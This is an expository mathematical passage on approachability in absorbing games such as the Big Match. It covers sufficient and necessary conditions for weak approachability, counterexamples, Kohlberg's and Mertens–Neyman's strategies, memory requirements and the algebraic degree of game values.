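Under the strict condition, Player 2 announces only $y$, Player 1 responds with both the ordinary mix $x$ and the rare quitting $\alpha$, and Player 2 then chooses $\beta$ knowing both. Under the intermediate condition, Player 1 still commits to $x$ before seeing $\beta$ but chooses $\alpha$ afterward. Under the lenient condition, Player 2 reveals both $y$ and $\beta$ before Player 1 chooses anything. Choosing later never hurts Player 1, so the strict condition implies the intermediate one, which implies the lenient one.

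The mixed actions $x$ and $y$ may include quitting actions. If $x$ quits with a fixed positive probability, play ends within a few days, and Player 2's column on those days determines the payoff. The measure $\beta$ covers this case. As the measure Player 2 gives to a column $j$ grows, the terms with $\beta$ dominate the others, and $R$ tends to the average frozen payoff of $x$ against $j$.

If neither player can quit, $R$ is $g(x,y)$ and all three conditions are equivalent to Blackwell's. They are also equivalent to his when only Player 1 can quit. When only Player 2 can quit, the strict and intermediate conditions are both equivalent to requiring a good reply that is also safe against quitting.

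### Why the strict condition is sufficient

Flesch and colleagues show that when the strict condition holds, Player 1 has at least one of two simple plans available. A mixed action is safe if its expected payoff against every quitting action of Player 2 lies in $C$.

The first plan is to repeat a single safe mixed action that quits with some probability $\gamma>0$. Its quitting part must also give a payoff vector in $C$ against every non-quitting column. The expected frozen payoff is then in $C$, whichever player ends the game. On average, at most $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ days pass before the day play ends (nine days if $\gamma=0.1$), so the payoffs on those days have negligible weight in a long game. Player 1 does not need to know the horizon.

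The other plan combines the methods for the one-sided games. Player 1 makes calibrated forecasts of Player 2's non-quitting actions, answers each with a safe mixture of non-quitting actions, and occasionally quits according to the schedule for a known horizon. Occasional quitting makes Player 1's mixture slightly unsafe. If payoff vectors have length at most 1 and Player 1 quits with probability $p_t$ on the day Player 2 ends the game, the expected frozen payoff can be up to $2p_t$ from $C$.

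Fortunately, $p_t$ is small when many days remain. If Player 1 caps the quitting share at $1-\eta$, then $p_t(T-t+1)$ stays below $1/\eta$, and the extra error in the average is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta T}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=1{,}000$, that is 0.02.

Here is a game in which the strict condition holds for the target {0}.

| Game that either player can end | L* | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top* | 1* | 0* |
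| Bottom | 0* | −1 |

Suppose Player 2 plays R and Player 1 plays Bottom, giving Top the measure $a$. If Player 2 gives L the measure $b$, the ratio is $-1/(1+a+b)$. A large enough $a$ brings this arbitrarily close to 0, whatever $b$ is. If $y$ instead gives L a probability $q>0$, the choice $a=(1-q)/q$ makes the ratio exactly 0 for every $b$.

Player 1 plays Top with probability 0.01 every day. If Player 2 ever picks L, play ends with an expected payoff of 0.01. If Player 2 keeps picking R, Player 1 loses 99 points in expectation before Top ends the game at 0. From day 10,000 on, the expected average is therefore between −0.01 and 0.01 against any strategy of Player 2, so {0} is even uniformly approachable.

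In the shifted Big Match, which differs from this table only in lacking the star on L, {0} is not uniformly approachable because Player 2 can keep playing L until Player 1 quits against it. In this game, the first L ends play, most likely against Bottom, so giving Player 2 a quitting action makes Player 1's task easier.

The realized average also ends up at 0 with probability at least 0.99. Flesch and colleagues use the same idea for pathwise approachability in general. It works whenever Player 1 has a safe non-quitting row and a quitting row whose payoff is in $C$ against every non-quitting column. Player 1 then plays the safe row nearly always and the quitting row occasionally.

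### Exchanging the players' roles

Flesch and colleagues prove that every weakly approachable set satisfies the lenient condition by applying the sufficiency result to Player 2. Suppose the lenient condition fails. Then Player 2 has a $y_0$ and a $\beta_0$ that keep $R$ at least a fixed positive distance from $C$, whatever $x$ and $\alpha$ Player 1 chooses. Let $E$ be the closure of the set of values of $R$ that Player 1 can produce against $y_0$ and $\beta_0$.

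The set $E$ is convex, although $R$ is not linear in $x$ and $\alpha$. If two choices of Player 1 have denominators $D_1$ and $D_2$, then mixing the choices with weights proportional to $\mu_1/D_1$ and $\mu_2/D_2$ gives the average of the two ratios with weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

The set $E$ can be treated as a target for Player 2. If Player 2 answers any $x$ with $y_0$ and $\beta_0$, then $R$ lies in $E$ whatever $\alpha$ Player 1 adds. This is the strict condition with the players exchanged, so Player 2 can weakly approach $E$. Since $E$ is at a positive distance from $C$, Player 2 weakly excludes $C$. Player 2 does not need forecasts, because $y_0$ and $\beta_0$ work against every $x$.

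Every convex set that meets the strict condition is weakly approachable, and every one that violates the lenient condition is weakly excludable. A convex set that meets only the lenient condition may or may not be weakly approachable, as two small games show.

### Two games in the gap

In the first game, only Player 1's action affects the payoff. Player 2 can end the game but cannot change what it pays.

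| Player 2 cannot affect the payoff | L* | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top* | 1* | 1* |
| Bottom | −1* | −1 |

Player 1 can approach {0} by tossing a fair coin once, on the first day, and playing Top if it lands heads and Bottom forever if it lands tails. The expected average payoff is 0 after every day, so {0} is both weakly and uniformly approachable.

The strict condition fails all the same. If $x$ contains any amount of Top, Player 2 gives R a large measure. With Top and Bottom equally likely, $y=\text{R}$, $\alpha=0$ and measure $b$ on R, for example, the ratio is

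$$\frac{b/2}{1+b/2},$$

which is 0.98 at $b=98$. A positive $\alpha$ does not help, since Player 2 can choose $b$ afterwards. If $x$ contains no Top, Player 2 gives L a large measure and drives the ratio to −1.

Neither $x$ nor $\alpha$ can describe a coin toss that happens only on the first day, because $x$ describes what Player 1 does every day and $\alpha$ describes what Player 1 does rarely throughout the game. The intermediate condition does hold, because Player 1 can play Bottom, see the measure $b$ that Player 2 gives to L, and then give Top the measure $1+b$, which makes the ratio 0.

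In the second game, every action quits.

| Game that ends on day one | L* | R* |
|---|---|---|
| Top* | 1* | 0* |
| Bottom* | 0* | −1* |

If Player 1 plays Top with probability $x$ and Player 2 picks L with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $x+q-1$ on the first day and every day after. Blackwell's condition holds for {0}, because Player 1 can answer every $q$ with $x=1-q$. But Player 1 has to choose $x$ without knowing $q$. Player 2 can then make the expected payoff $x$ by picking L or $x-1$ by picking R, and one of these is at least 1/2 away from 0, so Player 1 cannot approach {0}. Player 2 cannot exclude {0} either, because for any $q$ that Player 2 commits to, Player 1 can make the expected payoff 0 by choosing $x=1-q$.

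So {0} is neither approachable nor excludable, even if both players know the horizon. Weak determinacy therefore fails in generalized quitting games. The game in this counterexample lasts one day, so it is effectively a single round and lacks the repetition that lets Blackwell's player manage without knowing $q$.

The intermediate and lenient conditions both hold in this game, so neither is sufficient. Player 1 chooses $\alpha$ last and can give Top and Bottom huge measures in the ratio $1-q$ to $q$, which drives $R$ to 0. A huge $\alpha$ gives Player 1's late choice nearly all the weight in the formula, but in the actual game both players' first choices end play at once.

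These four payoffs have now appeared with several arrangements of stars. Blackwell's condition for {0} depends only on the payoffs, so it holds for every arrangement, but whether {0} is approachable depends on where the stars are.

| Quitting actions | Is {0} weakly approachable? | Is {0} uniformly approachable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Top | Yes | No |
| L | No | No |
| Top and L | Yes | Yes |
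| All four | No | No |

Player 2 cannot exclude {0} in any of the five games. Adding a quitting action can make the target easier to approach. When L is already a quitting action, making Top one too turns two failures to approach the target into successes.

### When ending the game takes two, or luck

In other absorbing games, ending play may require a particular pair of actions, and even that pair may end it only with some probability. *Absorbing games with irrational values* (Oliu-Barton, 2023) gives a family of such games, including the following one.

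| Game with an uncertain end | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 today, then 2* with probability 1/2 | 1* |
| Bottom | 1* | 2* |

If Player 1 plays Top and Player 2 plays L, the payoff that day is 0. With probability 1/2, play then ends and the payoff is 2 on every later day; otherwise the players choose again. Suppose Player 1 plays Top with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59. Against R, play ends immediately with an expected payoff of $\sqrt2$. Against L, play ends each day with probability $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71, and $g^*$ is 1. Dividing $g^*$ by that probability gives the expected payoff after play ends, which is again $\sqrt2$. By symmetry, Player 2 can keep Player 1's expected payoff from exceeding $\sqrt2$.

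The limit value is therefore irrational even though every payoff and probability in the table is rational. Oliu-Barton attributes this to the nonlinearity of the limit payoff, which is a ratio. If absorption is deterministic, the limit value can be irrational only if each player has at least three actions.

Flesch and colleagues gave one condition that is sufficient for weak approachability and a different one that is necessary. In *Weak Approachability of Convex Sets in Absorbing Games*, Ragel (2024) proved that both results hold for all absorbing games.

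In a generalized quitting game, Player 1 can work out how much the current stage will count before drawing an action, but in a general absorbing game, the chance that play ends at that stage can depend on the action drawn, and so can the stage's weight. To extend the calibration argument to general absorbing games, Ragel generalized Blackwell approachability to averages in which a stage's weight depends on past actions and on Player 1's current action.

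Ragel also showed that Player 1 can organize the strategy in blocks of fixed length. This bounds the memory it needs, so a finite automaton can carry it out. The stationary strategy for the discounted Big Match is an extreme example, with blocks of a single day. A finite automaton guarantees nothing in the Big Match when the horizon is unknown, but weak approachability lets Player 1 choose a different automaton for each horizon or discount rate.

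### Not knowing which game is being played

Vector targets arise naturally when a player does not know the payoffs. Suppose one of several absorbing games is drawn at random, with known probabilities, and only Player 2 learns which one. All the games have the same quitting actions. Player 1 sees Player 2's actions but not the payoffs, and can calculate the payoff that each possible game would have given. These payoffs form a vector with one coordinate per game. If Player 1 can approach the set of vectors whose coordinate $k$ is at least $w_k$ for every $k$, Player 1 earns about $w_k$ or more in game $k$, whichever game was drawn.

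Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used Blackwell's theorem in this way to construct optimal strategies for the uninformed player in ordinary repeated games, and Kohlberg extended the construction to players who observe each other's actions imperfectly. With absorbing states, Player 1 faces the difficulties described in the earlier sections. For example, the game might be either the Big Match or a copy with the columns swapped, with equal probability.

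| Two possible Big Matches | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Quit* | (1, 0)* | (0, 1)* |
| Stay | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The coordinates always add up to 1, so earning at least 1/2 in both games means hitting the point (1/2, 1/2). This is the two-sided target {1/2} of the ordinary Big Match, which Player 1 can hit exactly if the horizon is known. Player 2 can rule out anything better by tossing a coin, so the value is 1/2 for every known horizon.

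If the horizon is unknown, Player 1 cannot guarantee that much. As the argument about {1/2} showed, Player 2 can answer any strategy of Player 1 in the Big Match by pushing the long-run expected average down to 1/3 or lower, or else up to 2/3 or higher. Player 2 knows which game it is. If the answer pushes the average down, Player 2 uses it in the Big Match and tosses a coin in the copy. If it pushes the average up, Player 2 uses it in the copy, where it leaves Player 1 at most 1/3, and tosses the coin in the Big Match. Across the two games, Player 1 expects at most

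$$\frac12\left(\frac13+\frac12\right)=\frac5{12}.$$

Only the informed player can secure the limit value, as in the game from Sorin's 1984 paper. That paper and its 1985 sequel explicitly described the limit value for some Big Matches with two actions per player. Flesch and colleagues note that the sequel also explored the recursive nature of uniform approachability.

*Zero sum absorbing games with incomplete information on one side* (Rosenberg, 2000) proved that, for absorbing games in general, the values converge as the horizon grows or the discount rate falls to 0. The proof studies the Shapley operator, which computes the game's value today from the value of continuing tomorrow. Here the discounted value is the function of the uninformed player's beliefs that the operator leaves unchanged. Rosenberg obtained the limit from the operator's derivative with respect to the discount rate.

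Convergence does not imply that either player can guarantee the limit uniformly, that is, with one strategy for all long games. Jean-François Mertens conjectured that every stochastic game with private signals has a limit value, and that a player who is better informed than the opponent can guarantee it uniformly. Bruno Ziliotto found a counterexample to the general conjectures, but *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (Ziliotto, 2021) proves them for absorbing games in which the players receive private information only at the start. In these games, the limit value exists even if each player knows something that the other does not. If only one player has private information, that player can guarantee the limit value uniformly. Laraki had announced the existence of the limit for a wider class of irreversible games in an unpublished paper, but Ziliotto describes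 its proof as incomplete for the case in which both players have private information.

Ziliotto's proof replaces the game with one in which the players' beliefs are the state. Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so Ziliotto rounds them at random to points on a finite grid, keeping them correct on average. The rounding errors could accumulate over a long game. Ziliotto shows that they remain small if the total movement of the beliefs is bounded, and then constructs near-optimal strategies that reveal information sparingly enough to keep that movement bounded.

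Proving that a limit exists does not give a formula for it. Flesch and colleagues suggest that approachability in absorbing games could help find such a formula, as well as optimal strategies for the player who does not know which game is being played.

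## Near-optimal play in all absorbing games

When the payoff is a single number that Player 1 wants to maximize, the target is one-sided and uniform determinacy holds again. In *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, Kohlberg (1974) proved that the values of the $n$-day games converge in every absorbing game with finitely many actions. If both players have the same information, the limit is also the uniform value. Kwon and colleagues later derived near-optimal play in absorbing games from approachability.

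### How Kohlberg generalized the counting rule

Kohlberg's strategy for the Big Match uses the same count $k$ as Blackwell and Ferguson's, the number of R's minus the number of L's. Player 1 fixes a small number $\xi$ and quits with probability $\xi^2$ if $k$ is zero or negative, and with probability $\xi^2(1-\xi)^k$ if $k$ is positive. The quitting probability never exceeds $\xi^2$, whereas in Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy it rises to 1.

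*The Big Match in Small Space*, by Hansen and colleagues, gives a proof for rules of this kind. Think of the count as a path that goes up one step after an R and down one step after an L. Between any two neighboring heights, up-steps and down-steps alternate. Quitting on an up-step means quitting against R, which pays 0, and quitting on a down-step pays 1. The quitting probabilities for the two directions differ by a factor of at most $1-\xi$, so an earlier chance to win nearly balances each chance to lose. The only exceptions are the first up-steps from heights 0, 1, 2 and so on. The quitting probabilities on these add up to at most

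$$\xi^2+\xi^2(1-\xi)+\xi^2(1-\xi)^2+\dots=\xi,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{quit against R})\le \xi+\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{quit against L})}{1-\xi}.$$

If $\xi=0.01$ and Player 1 is certain to quit eventually, the frozen payoff is 1 with probability at least 0.49. Player 1 is certain to quit if the count is zero or negative on infinitely many days. Otherwise the count is eventually always positive, and staying earns more than 1/2 a day on average.

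Kohlberg extended the rule to generalized Big Match games, in which Player 1 has one row that never ends play and another that may end it whichever column Player 2 chooses. Here is an example with value 0.

| Generalized Big Match | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Try to quit | 2* | −2, final with probability 1/2 |
| Stay | −2 | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff in the top row by the probability that it becomes final gives 2 and −1. The count now moves by the opposite of these amounts, down two after an L and up one after an R. In this game the count equals the total that staying has earned, so Player 1 becomes more willing to quit as that total falls. A step of two crosses two heights, so it counts twice in the proof, matching the expected frozen payoff against L, which is twice the size of the expected loss against R. With more columns the count may differ from the total, but a large enough loss from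 staying still forces the count below zero.

Kohlberg then showed that every absorbing game can be reduced to a generalized Big Match. His argument proved only that a reduction exists. Hansen and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time.

### Adjusting the discount rate

In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. For any small error, each player has a strategy that guarantees the value to within that error in all sufficiently long games and at all sufficiently low discount rates.

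As in the Big Match, a stationary strategy that is optimal at one discount rate can fail in a much longer game. Mertens and Neyman solve this by having Player 1 play each day as if future payoffs were discounted, but change the discount rate in response to past payoffs. Good payoffs lower the rate, which makes Player 1 more patient, and bad payoffs raise it.

Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, wrote out this strategy for absorbing games. Let $v$ be the value, $\delta$ a small tolerance and $M$ a large number. Player 1 keeps a score $s_k$, which starts at $M$ or higher, and updates it after each day's payoff $g_k$:

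$$s_{k+1}=\max\{M,\; s_k+g_k-v+5\delta\},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{s_k^2}.$$

On day $k$, Player 1 chooses a mixed action that secures at least $v-\delta$ when today's payoff has weight $\lambda_k$, the discount rate, and continued play is worth $v-\delta$. In the Big Match, Player 1 can do this by quitting with probability $\lambda_k/(1+\lambda_k)=1/(s_k^2+1)$. This is close to Blackwell and Ferguson's inverse-square rule, because an R raises the score by about 1/2 and an L lowers it by about 1/2.

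To see why the strategy works, suppose first that the score never hits its floor $M$. Adding up the daily changes gives

$$\bar g_n=v-5\delta+\frac{s_{n+1}-s_1}{n}.$$

The score cannot fall below $M$, so the average payoff cannot stay far below $v-5\delta$ for long. This argument needs a correction when the score is at $M$, because the maximum in the formula then cancels part of a loss. Player 2 might try to exploit this by keeping the score at $M$.

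Mertens and colleagues rule this out by assigning a worth to each day, equal to $v-\delta-1/s_k$ while play continues and to the frozen payoff after absorption. This worth rises in expectation by at least $2\delta\lambda_k$ a day, which is $2\delta/M^2$ at the floor. Since the worth is bounded, so is the expected number of days at the floor, and the canceled losses become negligible in a long game. Because the worth rises in expectation, the expected frozen payoff is also good enough if play ends. Player 1 therefore guarantees at least $v-7\delta$ in every long enough game.

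Under Blackwell's rule, Player 1 quits much more readily. If the average in the Big Match is 0.49, the rule requires the even mix, so Player 1 quits with probability 1/2, whether the shortfall is one point after 100 days or 100 points after 10,000. Under the score rule with a floor of 1,000, Player 1's daily probability of quitting never exceeds one in a million. A shortfall makes quitting somewhat more likely, but Player 1 doesn't try to correct the average immediately.

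In a general stochastic game, the value at rate $\lambda$ replaces the constant $v-\delta$. Changing the rate then also changes the values of the states, and the proof must bound these changes. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg had shown that discounted values can be written as series in fractional powers of $\lambda$, which gives such a bound. Their algebraic argument requires finitely many actions. In an absorbing game, the argument is unnecessary because $v-\delta$ is constant, so Mertens and colleagues could also prove that a uniform value exists when the players choose from compact sets, such as all numbers from 0 to 1.

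### How much Player 1 must remember

After $n$ days of staying in the Big Match, there are $2^n$ possible lists of Player 2's picks. The count takes only $2n+1$ values at most, and the number of memory states needed for Mertens and Neyman's score also grows in proportion to $n$.

A player's memory is a state that the player updates each day using the old state and the latest actions. The update may be random. Player 1 then chooses an action using only the current memory state, the state of the game and sometimes a clock that gives the day number. What Player 1 can guarantee in the Big Match depends on all of these features.

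| Memory states | Updating | Can Player 2 see the state? | Clock | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Any fixed number | Random | No | No | 0 |
| Any fixed number | Deterministic | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Any fixed number | Random | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Two | Random | No | Yes | Nearly 1/2 |
| On the order of $\log n$ | Random | Yes | No | Nearly 1/2 |

*The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* settled a long-standing open question by showing that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, Player 1 has a strategy with a clock and two memory states that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value in all sufficiently long games. The strategy divides time into epochs whose lengths never decrease but become a vanishing fraction of the elapsed time. In each epoch, Player 1 tests anew whether the payoff from staying is too low, so Player 1 doesn't need to carry a count from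 one epoch to the next.

Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021), in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory*, extended the result to every absorbing game with finite or compact action sets. Their strategy uses the clock and three memory states, one fewer than two bits can encode.

These strategies work only if Player 2 cannot see the memory state. If the updates were deterministic, Player 2 could calculate the state from past play, so Player 1 has to update the memory at random and keep the result private.

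*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, by Hansen and colleagues, proves that a strategy with a fixed number $K$ of publicly visible memory states cannot guarantee Player 1 a positive payoff in the Big Match, even with a clock. Player 2 starts with a plan to always pick R. Under this plan, Player 1 is very unlikely to quit after some late day. On each later day when Player 1 would still expect a payoff of at least some small $\delta$, there is a memory state that Player 1 is reasonably likely to be in but seldom quits from. Player 2 changes the plan to pick L in that state, so that staying there earns Player 1 a payoff of 0.

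Player 2 keeps revising each new plan in the same way. On each day, Player 2 can switch from R to L in at most $K$ memory states, so on any late enough day at most $K+1$ of the plans give Player 1 an expected payoff of $\delta$ or more. Player 2 can therefore make more than $(K+1)/\delta$ plans and choose one at random before the game. For $K=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, 301 plans are enough to keep Player 1's expected payoff below 0.02 on every late enough day. Player 2 cannot follow these plans if the memory is private, because they depend on the memory state.

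Private randomness can also replace most of the counting when there is no clock. In the strategy from *The Big Match in Small Space*, Player 1 watches Player 2 only on randomly chosen days, stays on all others, and applies a counting rule to the sample. The twentieth epoch, for example, lasts about a million days, and Player 1 samples 8,000 of them in 20 batches of 400. The count restarts with each batch, so it stays between −400 and 400. Player 2 doesn't know which days are sampled and so cannot behave differently on them. With high probability, the number of memory states used by day $n$ is at most a fixed power of $\log n$. The method extends to all absorbing games.

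If Player 1 only wants the average to keep returning to near the value, and accepts long bad stretches in between, the number of states can grow as slowly as desired, as long as it grows without limit.

The strategy in the 2025 paper on public memory needs no secrecy and works in every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. It is a version of Mertens and Neyman's strategy in which the score takes only the values $M, \gamma M, \gamma^2M,\dots$ for some $\gamma$ slightly above 1. Suppose $\gamma=1.01$, the score is 10,000, and a good day should raise it by 0.5. The next available value is 10,100, so Player 1 moves there with probability 0.5/100 and otherwise leaves the score unchanged, which keeps the expected change at 0.5. Covering scores ten times as large requires only about 231 more memory states.

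For every $\varepsilon$, there is a constant $K_\varepsilon$ of order $1/\varepsilon$ such that the highest memory state reached by day $n$ is below $K_\varepsilon\log n$ with probability at least $1-1/n^2$. The strategy needs no clock, but if Player 1 may use one for memory updates, the logarithmic bound holds with certainty.

In the Big Match, if Player 1 updates memory without randomness or a clock, the memory needs at least on the order of $n$ states by day $n$. The same update rule applies every day, so if no new state becomes reachable on one day, none becomes reachable later. The memory is then finite, and it doesn't help Player 1 because Player 2 can calculate its state.

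A public-memory strategy keeps its guarantee even if the opponent can read its memory. This is useful when the strategy runs on a computer with backups, because an opponent who can read any copy of a private memory learns the secret. It is not known whether a clock and finitely many private states are enough in every stochastic game, or whether Player 1 could manage with fewer than $\log n$ public states.

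### If Player 2 cannot adapt

Player 1 needs less memory if Player 2 has to use the same mixed action every day. *Playing against a stationary opponent* studies this case because it is connected to planning under uncertainty, where nature's probabilities are unknown but fixed. Against such an opponent in the Big Match, a single coin toss before the first day is enough, as shown earlier. The paper adds to this game a column in which play never ends.

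| Big Match with a neutral column | L | R | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to quit | 1* | 0* | 1/2 |
| Stay | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose Player 2 picks Neutral with probability $q$ and otherwise always picks L, or otherwise always picks R. Let $N$ be the number of times Player 1 plans to use the top row. Play survives all these attempts with probability $\mathbb{E}[q^N]$, so Player 1's long-run expected payoff is

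$$1-\mathbb{E}[q^N]\left(1-\frac q2\right)\ \text{with L},\qquad \mathbb{E}[q^N]\left(1-\frac q2\right)\ \text{with R}.$$

Both are at least 1/2 only if $\mathbb{E}[q^N]=1/(2-q)$. This holds for every $q$ below 1 only if $N$ is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on.

Player 1 can produce this distribution by tossing a fair coin every day, trying to quit after each head and staying forever after the first tail. Two memory states are enough, because Player 1 only has to remember whether a tail has come up. No Markov strategy can even approximate this distribution of the number of attempts, because it makes independent draws on different days.

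Two memory states are also enough to play within any small error of optimal in every absorbing game where each player has a set of ending actions and play can end exactly when both players use one of theirs. The paper gives another absorbing game in which Player 1 must observe Player 2's actions to play nearly optimally, even though Player 2 never adapts.

### How complicated the value can be

Some absorbing games have simple optimal strategies but complicated values. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) determines exactly which values are possible when all payoffs and probabilities are rational.

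A real number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with rational coefficients, not all of them zero, and its degree is the lowest degree of any such equation. The number $\sqrt2$ has degree 2, and $\sqrt[3]{3}$ has degree 3. If each player has $m$ actions, the possible values are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most $m$. A game with two actions per player can therefore have the value $\sqrt2$ but not $\sqrt[3]{3}$. The value cannot be $\pi$ for any $m$, because $\pi$ is not algebraic.

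Earlier work had shown that the degree is at most $m$. Oliu-Barton and Vigeral conjectured the converse in 2023, and Asadi and Chatterjee proved it. Their games are recursive, meaning that the payoff is 0 until play ends. Every pair of actions can also end play, so both players have optimal stationary strategies.

If every pair of actions can end play, a single equation determines the value. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that row $i$ and column $j$ end play, and $w_{ij}$ the payoff that then becomes final. The value is the only number $z$ for which the one-round game with payoffs

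$$q_{ij}(w_{ij}-z)$$

has value 0. The payoffs before absorption do not matter, because play ends after a negligible share of a long game.

Oliu-Barton's game with the value $\sqrt2$, described in the previous section, gives the table

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12(2-z) & 1-z\\ 1-z & 2-z\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $1-z^2/2$, which is zero at $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$. At $-\sqrt2$ all four entries are positive, so the one-round game has a positive value, which leaves $\sqrt2$ as the solution. With $m$ actions per player, the determinant is a polynomial of degree at most $m$, and for each algebraic number Asadi and Chatterjee had to find a game whose equation is solved by that number and not by another root of the determinant. They constructed a rational table for which, at the desired $z$, each player has a mixed action that makes the expected payoff 0 whatever the other player does.

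In *The Big Match in Small Space*, Hansen and colleagues approximate the value of any absorbing game in polynomial time, even when it is irrational, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In Oliu-Barton's example, the one-round game has a value of about 0.01 at $z=1.4$ and about −0.07 at $z=1.5$, so the value of the absorbing game lies between 1.4 and 1.5.

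## Deriving near-optimal play from approachability

Blackwell's strategy fails in the Big Match when applied to the average payoff, because it makes Player 1 quit far too often. Kwon and colleagues showed that a modified version works when applied to a vector with two coordinates, one tracking the payoffs from continued play and the other tracking the expected consequences of quitting. By controlling both, Player 1 comes close to the value in all sufficiently long games with a single strategy. The first version of their paper, from 2023, covered only the Big Match, and the revised version covers every absorbing game with finite or compact action sets.

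### Two accounts in the Big Match

Rescale the Big Match so that a right guess pays 1 and a wrong guess pays −1. The value is then 0. Let $e_t$ be 1 if Player 2 picks L on day $t$ and −1 if Player 2 picks R. Quitting that day pays $e_t$ forever, and staying pays $-e_t$ for one day. Let $a_t$ be the probability that Player 1 quits on day $t$ if still playing, and let

$$c_t=(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_{t-1})$$

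be the chance that Player 1 is still playing at the start of that day. As in the proof for Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, it is enough to consider fixed sequences of picks. Against such a sequence, the expected average payoff is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g_T]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{s<t}c_s a_s e_s+c_t(2a_t-1)e_t\Big].$$

The inner sum is what earlier quits contribute to day $t$, and the last term is the result of the choices on day $t$. Player 1 does well if neither part falls far below 0.

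A natural first attempt is to give Player 1 the vector payoff

$$-c_t e_t\,(a_t,\;2a_t-1)$$

each day, with the vectors that have no positive coordinate as the target. A positive first coordinate means that quitting did harm, and a positive second coordinate means that the day went badly. Blackwell's condition holds, because Player 1 can quit if L is at least as likely as R and stay otherwise.

But the resulting strategy still quits too readily. If Player 1 stays on the first day and Player 2 picks L, the half-space condition requires Player 1 to mix evenly between staying and quitting on day two. If Player 2 then picks R, the possible quit counts in the auxiliary problem as an error of 1/2 on a single day, which later days can offset.

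Player 1 therefore has to keep the total of the first coordinate small, but Blackwell's theorem only makes the average small. Its usual bound allows the total to grow like $\sqrt T$. If Player 2 always picks R, the contribution of earlier quits tends to minus the probability that Player 1 ever quits. To keep this contribution above $-\varepsilon$, Player 1 must quit with probability at most $\varepsilon$ over the whole game against this opponent.

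### A cap on the daily risk

Kwon and colleagues cap the quitting probability at a small number $\mu_t$ that falls over time. But a cap alone would break Blackwell's condition. If $a_t$ is tiny, $2a_t-1$ is close to −1, so Player 1 has almost no influence on the second coordinate. That coordinate is positive whenever Player 2 picks L, whatever Player 1 does within the cap.

They solve this by replacing $2a_t-1$ with $a_t/\mu_t-1$, which runs from −1 to 0 as $a_t$ goes from 0 to the cap. The auxiliary payoff becomes

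$$r_t=-c_t e_t\Big(a_t,\;\frac{a_t}{\mu_t}-1\Big).$$

Player 1 can now meet Blackwell's condition within the cap. If L is at least as likely as R, quitting with probability $\mu_t$ makes the second coordinate 0 and the expected first coordinate at most 0. If R is more likely, staying makes the first coordinate 0 and the expected second coordinate negative.

The new account is too generous to Player 1. If Player 1 quits with probability $\mu_t$, the day counts as 0 in the second coordinate, even though Player 1 most likely stays and loses a point if Player 2 picks L. The omitted part of the expected average payoff is

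$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t a_t\Big(2-\frac1{\mu_t}\Big)e_t.$$

Each $c_t a_t$ is the probability of quitting on day $t$, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. The omitted part is therefore at most $(2+1/\mu_T)/T$ in absolute value, and it tends to 0 if $T\mu_T$ tends to infinity. A player who quits each day with probability $\mu$ lasts about $1/\mu$ days, so the uncounted losses stop after a small fraction of a long game.

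The auxiliary problem has no absorbing state. Its payoffs depend on the probability $a_t$, not on whether Player 1 actually quits, so Player 1 can keep correcting the accumulated payoffs for as long as the real game continues.

### Different speeds for the two coordinates

The harm from quitting must stay bounded in total, but the shortfall from staying only has to be small on average. Kwon and colleagues achieve this by changing how they measure distance from day to day. In the Big Match, they use the inner product

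$$\langle u,v\rangle_t=u_1v_1+\mu_t^2\,u_2v_2,$$

which gives the second coordinate less weight as $\mu_t$ falls. Write $\|u\|_t$ for the corresponding length.

Their general bound applies to any target $C$ that is a closed convex cone. Suppose that Player 1 satisfies the half-space condition each day with that day's inner product, and that no vector gets longer when the inner product changes. Then the distance from the total payoff to $C$, measured on day $n$, satisfies

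$$d_n\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t,\;C\Big)\le\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|r_t\|_t^2}.$$

The proof is the squared-distance argument from Blackwell's theorem. The cross term is at most zero, so each day adds at most $\|r_t\|_t^2$ to the squared distance, and switching to the next inner product never increases the distance. With a fixed inner product, dividing by $n$ gives Blackwell's usual bound. For other closed convex targets, Kwon and colleagues follow Abernethy and colleagues in adding a constant coordinate, which loses a factor of at most 2.

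In the Big Match, let $H_n$ and $S_n$ be the totals of the first and second coordinates after $n$ days, with 0 in place of a negative total. The distance to the target is then $\sqrt{H_n^2+\mu_n^2S_n^2}$, so

$$H_n\le\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|r_t\|_t^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S_n\le\frac1{\mu_n}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\|r_t\|_t^2}.$$

We take the cap to be $\mu_t=\varepsilon t^{-3/4}$. The squared length of $r_t$ is $c_t^2\,[a_t^2+(\mu_t-a_t)^2]$, which is at most $\mu_t^2$ because $a_t$ lies between 0 and $\mu_t$. Kwon and colleagues use the rougher bound $3\mu_t^2$. With this bound, the sum under the root is at most $9\varepsilon^2$, since the terms $t^{-3/2}$ sum to less than 3. So $H_n$ is at most $3\varepsilon$ at every date, and $S_n$ is at most $3n^{3/4}$.

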